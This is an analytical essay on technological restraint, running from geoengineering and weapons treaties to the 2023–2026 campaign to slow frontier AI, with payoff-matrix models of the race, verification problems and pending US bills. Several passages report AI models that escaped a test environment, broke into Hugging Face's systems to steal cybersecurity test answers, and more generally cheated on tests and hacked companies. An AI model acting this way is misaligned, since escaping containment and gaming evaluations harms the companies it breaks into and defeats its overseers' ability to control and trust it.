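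Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a respected atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But Heninger found only two serious attempts to test stratospheric particles outdoors between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Most climate scientists were opposed, so public funders rarely paid for the work, and environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, campaigned against particular experiments. Large countries have been unwilling to use the technique without field data, which the opposition has kept anyone from collecting.

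*Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* identifies eight reasons for opposition in the statements of governments, campaigners and academics. They include the physical risks, the fear that countries would put off cutting emissions, and the belief that no one could govern the technology fairly. Local politicians can stop a trial on their own. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) recounts how a city council shut down an experiment with a machine that sprayed sea-salt mist, a step towards making clouds more reflective.

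This restraint has little basis in law. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed and existing systems of governance as unfit for the problem. A June 2026 opinion piece in CleanTechnica, hostile to geoengineering as a whole, focuses mainly on private companies. It names Stardust, which is developing geoengineering technology for profit, and Reflect Orbital, which wants to put giant mirrors in orbit to sell light. It criticizes a "total absence of governance". Scientific disapproval restrains people who need grants and the respect of colleagues, but a company with private investors can proceed without either.

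A country that used geoengineering first would gain almost no competitive advantage, because it would pay the full cost and cool its rivals as well as itself. The effects would differ by region, and a country might value control over global temperature, but other countries would have more reason to enjoy the cooling for free, or to object to it, than to copy it. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, a tiny part of the worldwide gain. Companies could change this by selling geoengineering at a profit, if governments or buyers of "cooling credits" were willing to pay.

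### Does restraint work only when little is at stake?

A defender of Dafoe's mechanism could reply that restraint succeeds only when a technology offers little advantage. The comparison below covers the three cases and lists the two nuclear efforts separately.

| Case | Advantage to a defector | How visible defection was | Who had to agree | What restraint prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power, larger for a poor state | Very hard to see without inspections | One country in 1969, then all treaty members | American development and stockpiles, but not Soviet ones |
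| Baruch Plan | Very large | Tests visible, early work hidden | Above all, the two superpowers | Nothing |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Large, but smaller for a protected ally | Fairly visible, through inspections and tests | Nearly every state | Most of the expected spread |
| Solar geoengineering | Little over rivals, since all share the cooling | Large-scale use visible, small releases easy to miss | No formal agreement | Most outdoor tests, and so far any large-scale use |

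Geoengineering fits the determinist's reply well. AI Impacts concedes the general point in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* Its biggest reason for doubting its three cases is that no one can say who would have captured the value. A drug company that infected volunteers to test a covid vaccine might have saved thousands of lives without selling many more doses. Nuclear power is a somewhat better case for the group, because switching from coal could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, and part of that would go to identifiable buyers and sellers of electricity. The group estimates that American safety rules have raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Italy banned nuclear power altogether, but neither Italy nor the United States has suffered a shock like Japan's in 1853.

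Non-proliferation fits the determinist's reply badly, unless the determinist says that American protection made a bomb less valuable to West Germany or Japan. It did, but governments adopted that policy partly to keep their allies from building bombs. If governments can reduce a technology's advantage through alliances, inspections and penalties, then the reply no longer shows that restraint is hopeless where the stakes are high, only that governments would have to reduce that advantage.

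Maas's essay *No True Scotland* addresses a related way of dismissing awkward cases, which is to say that premodern societies don't count as evidence about technology. He considers five tests of a "true" technological civilisation, such as impressive monuments, military staying power or a contribution to the Industrial Revolution. He finds that each one either excludes societies arbitrarily or fails to settle which technologies mattered. He would rather admit the cases and then argue about their weight. He worries that people will keep narrowing the evidence until their theory can't be wrong. He says he has separately rebutted a claim closer to the objection about small advantages, that societies diverged only in "frivolous" technologies.

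His warning also applies to that objection. If a technology's value is judged by whether countries gave it up, every abandoned technology counts as having little use and every adopted one as irresistible, so no case could count against the theory. The remedy is to judge the advantage by what people believed before they knew the outcome. For biological weapons in 1969, that evidence is divided. The generals wanted to keep them and trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale, but the president's advisers thought the country could do without them. Nixon may also have wanted other countries to believe the weapons were useless, and a determinist who now calls them useless is repeating that message.

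Advocates of restraint can cheat in the other direction by counting everything the world would have gained from a technology as a benefit that someone turned down. For geoengineering, this would inflate the incentive from perhaps $10 billion a year to several trillion.

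## The campaign to slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, made an early case for slowing AI in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She wrote that people who feared a catastrophe from AI were working hard to make it safe but had hardly considered building it more slowly, an idea she thought they had dismissed too quickly. She argued that researchers can refuse dangerous projects and governments can regulate, so a slowdown need not begin with a worldwide ban. She pointed to valuable technologies that societies had declined to pursue. She also doubted that "arms race" was the right term for AI development, since the winner might die along with everyone else.

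Garrison Lovely (in the Guardian in July 2025) and Nate Sharpe have also argued against treating advanced AI as inevitable. Such arguments can show that a slowdown is possible, but campaigners still had to say who should slow down and who would make them do so.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it, but the leading companies kept training. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign. He thought there was some hope while the race had only a few leaders who knew each other, and that a moratorium would let strangers catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to ban frontier development outright and to be willing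 to bomb a rogue data centre.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later published a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations, less than most estimates of what it took to train GPT-4. Members would place under monitoring every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They could keep using existing models. They could respond to a country that defied the ban with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, force. The drafters concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

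Other campaigners have made less detailed demands or asked for a shorter delay. More than 50,000 people had signed a statement against superintelligence when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signers want the work prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. Their plan is compatible with Dafoe's view that competition wins eventually, since they disagree with him only about the date.

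### How the companies' position moved

At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause too. He replied, "I think so," according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright, who wrote the Nonzero article, thought Hassabis's "I think so" was easy to say because nobody expected the other companies to agree. The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces both the caveat and Wright's comment.

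A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a stronger promise. Since 2023 it had committed to pausing development if its models reached dangerous capabilities before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive gave TIME much the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

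The change is good evidence for the part of Dafoe's mechanism in which people adapt before competition hurts them. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and changed its policy in anticipation. The company still accepts unilateral restraint where competition is weak. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their models are safe, until it can do the same.

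Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited the limits of its tests in its announcement, saying that they often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models appeared before the studies were finished. An international agreement triggered by a capability threshold would have the same problem.

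In June Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism that would give the world the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It said it expected to use that option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May, and warns that AI systems might eventually design their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that not everyone accepted the warning.

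In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the financial industry funds and the government oversees. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, they would need to pass the review to sell in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if one seemed necessary. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

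A week after Hassabis published his plan, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 28 July employees of several frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) includes the full text in his commentary, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want to be able to slow down, but they do not call for a pause.

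That distinction helped attract signatures. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

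The signers disagree about what they want. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but prefers planning to panicking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, complained that the wording was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way experts disagree about AI, officials would close it at once.

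### The race as a game

The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). All of them may be safer if they slow down together, but each stands to lose by slowing alone. In this example with illustrative numbers, developers A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

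| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

Suppose they sign an agreement under which inspectors detect racing with probability *d*, and a racer who is caught loses *S*. The average penalty for racing is then *d* × *S*. Racing was worth exactly 1 more than slowing, whatever the other side did, so slowing becomes the better choice once *d* × *S* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch half of racers (*d* = 0.5), *S* must exceed 2. If they catch only one in ten, *S* must exceed 10, which is far more than either side could win by racing. Weak verification therefore requires penalties so harsh that a cheat may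 doubt anyone would impose them.

Grace objects to the arms-race picture by changing the payoffs. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both sides with −10 instead of their usual payoff. Racing against a rival who slows is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 4 − 14*p*, which is less than 3 once *p* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent. With *p* at 20 per cent, the payoffs are as follows.

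| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | −2, 1.2 |
| **A races** | 1.2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

If A trusts B to slow down, A now does better by slowing too, even with no penalty for racing. But if A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, because B has already created the danger and A might as well compete for the prize. If disaster is certain, though, racing gains nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which both sides may slow down or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other. Verification still helps, mainly by showing each side that the other has slowed down.

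Hassabis and Anthropic both said they would slow down if everyone else did, which makes sense only in the second game. That is some evidence that they believe they are in that game, although such a promise is easy to make when its condition is unlikely to be met. Which game they are in also depends on what each side believes about the danger. A government that puts *p* at 2 per cent still values racing against a slower rival at 3.72, so it has a reason to cheat, even if its rival is terrified. Soares says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent, while others put it above 90 per cent. The 7 per cent threshold in this example falls inside the lower range.

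### Keeping an agreement

An agreement is easier to keep when few parties can break it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. Frontier training also takes enormous clusters of specialised chips, which need buildings and power that a foreign government can look for.

It is much harder to tell what a cluster is doing. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that their inputs have many other uses. A data centre could serve customers by day and train a model by night. Automated research makes training even harder to detect, because an AI agent running experiments for its developer may look much the same from outside as one working for a paying customer. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or to company records, so rivals would have to trust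 them with commercial and military secrets. Anthropic points out that governments have built verification regimes for other complex technologies, but that these took decades.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall those files, so an agreement could cover only later models. American companies and officials fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. The fear is reasonable, but part of China's progress may depend on American progress. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that an American official called this the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. To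 the extent that the official is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, though they could still do their own research.

Falling costs make any agreement harder to maintain over time, but two similar-looking figures have different implications because they measure different costs. Dafoe's 2025 figure was that a developer's cost of training a given model falls about tenfold every two years, or roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that what a user pays to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The user's cost can fall because someone else has released a smaller or more efficient model.

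The cost of training determines how many groups could secretly break a limit on new models. A halt to training would not take away abilities that already exist, and the number of people who can afford those depends on the cost of use. Epoch's estimate does not imply that the number of possible frontier developers is growing 13-fold a year. But even at Dafoe's slower rate, a fixed limit on computing would allow better models each year, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

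### Backfire, tyranny and a pause without end

Some critics accept that a pause is possible but think it would be a mistake. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that safety researchers would learn less if they could study only old models. She also argued that a pause would push work towards countries with looser rules, and that because chips would keep improving, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended. A worldwide pause would avoid some of these problems, but enforcing it could require something close to tyranny.

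The point about safety research was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The Hugging Face break-in gave researchers plenty of misbehaviour to study in existing models, and AI agents can now do more of the research. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, and they closed 97 per cent of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, a year of halted training would allow more safety work now than in 2023. The danger of a sudden leap remains unless the agreement also limits the stock of chips.

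Belrose's worry about tyranny depends on how small a project the authorities have to find. Monitoring a few dozen giant data centres is a modest intrusion, but monitoring every group of 17 top-end chips, as the draft treaty would require, reaches universities and ordinary businesses. As training becomes cheaper, enforcing a long pause requires monitoring smaller projects.

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), objected that a temporary pause might never end, and that people would go without the wealth and medical progress AI could bring. Nuclear power gives this fear some support, since safety rules have raised its costs for decades. The 2025 statement against superintelligence is open to Barnett's objection because its conditions have no deadline and a determined opponent could always deny that scientists agree. The AI Futures Project's plan does have a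 date. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. An expiry date would limit the harm from a mistake, but it would also tempt developers to stockpile chips and wait.

A slowdown would also have more immediate costs. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors, including ordinary savers, would resist one. Mowshowitz, who endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that until the break-in he had opposed forcing companies to slow down, because the available tools were poor and it was too early. He still wanted governments to prepare, because they would have no time to prepare in an emergency.

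### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government has shown that it can delay or suspend a model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and how officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency. The restrictions also applied to release, and a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

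In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published in September, the sponsors of three state laws described recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking into companies as a warning shot. The same month, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that AI executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose the restraint they felt unable to adopt alone.

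By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none of them, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what the campaigners want, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see work that a test before release would miss. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

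President Donald Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In talks with American officials in July, the Chinese side had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported.
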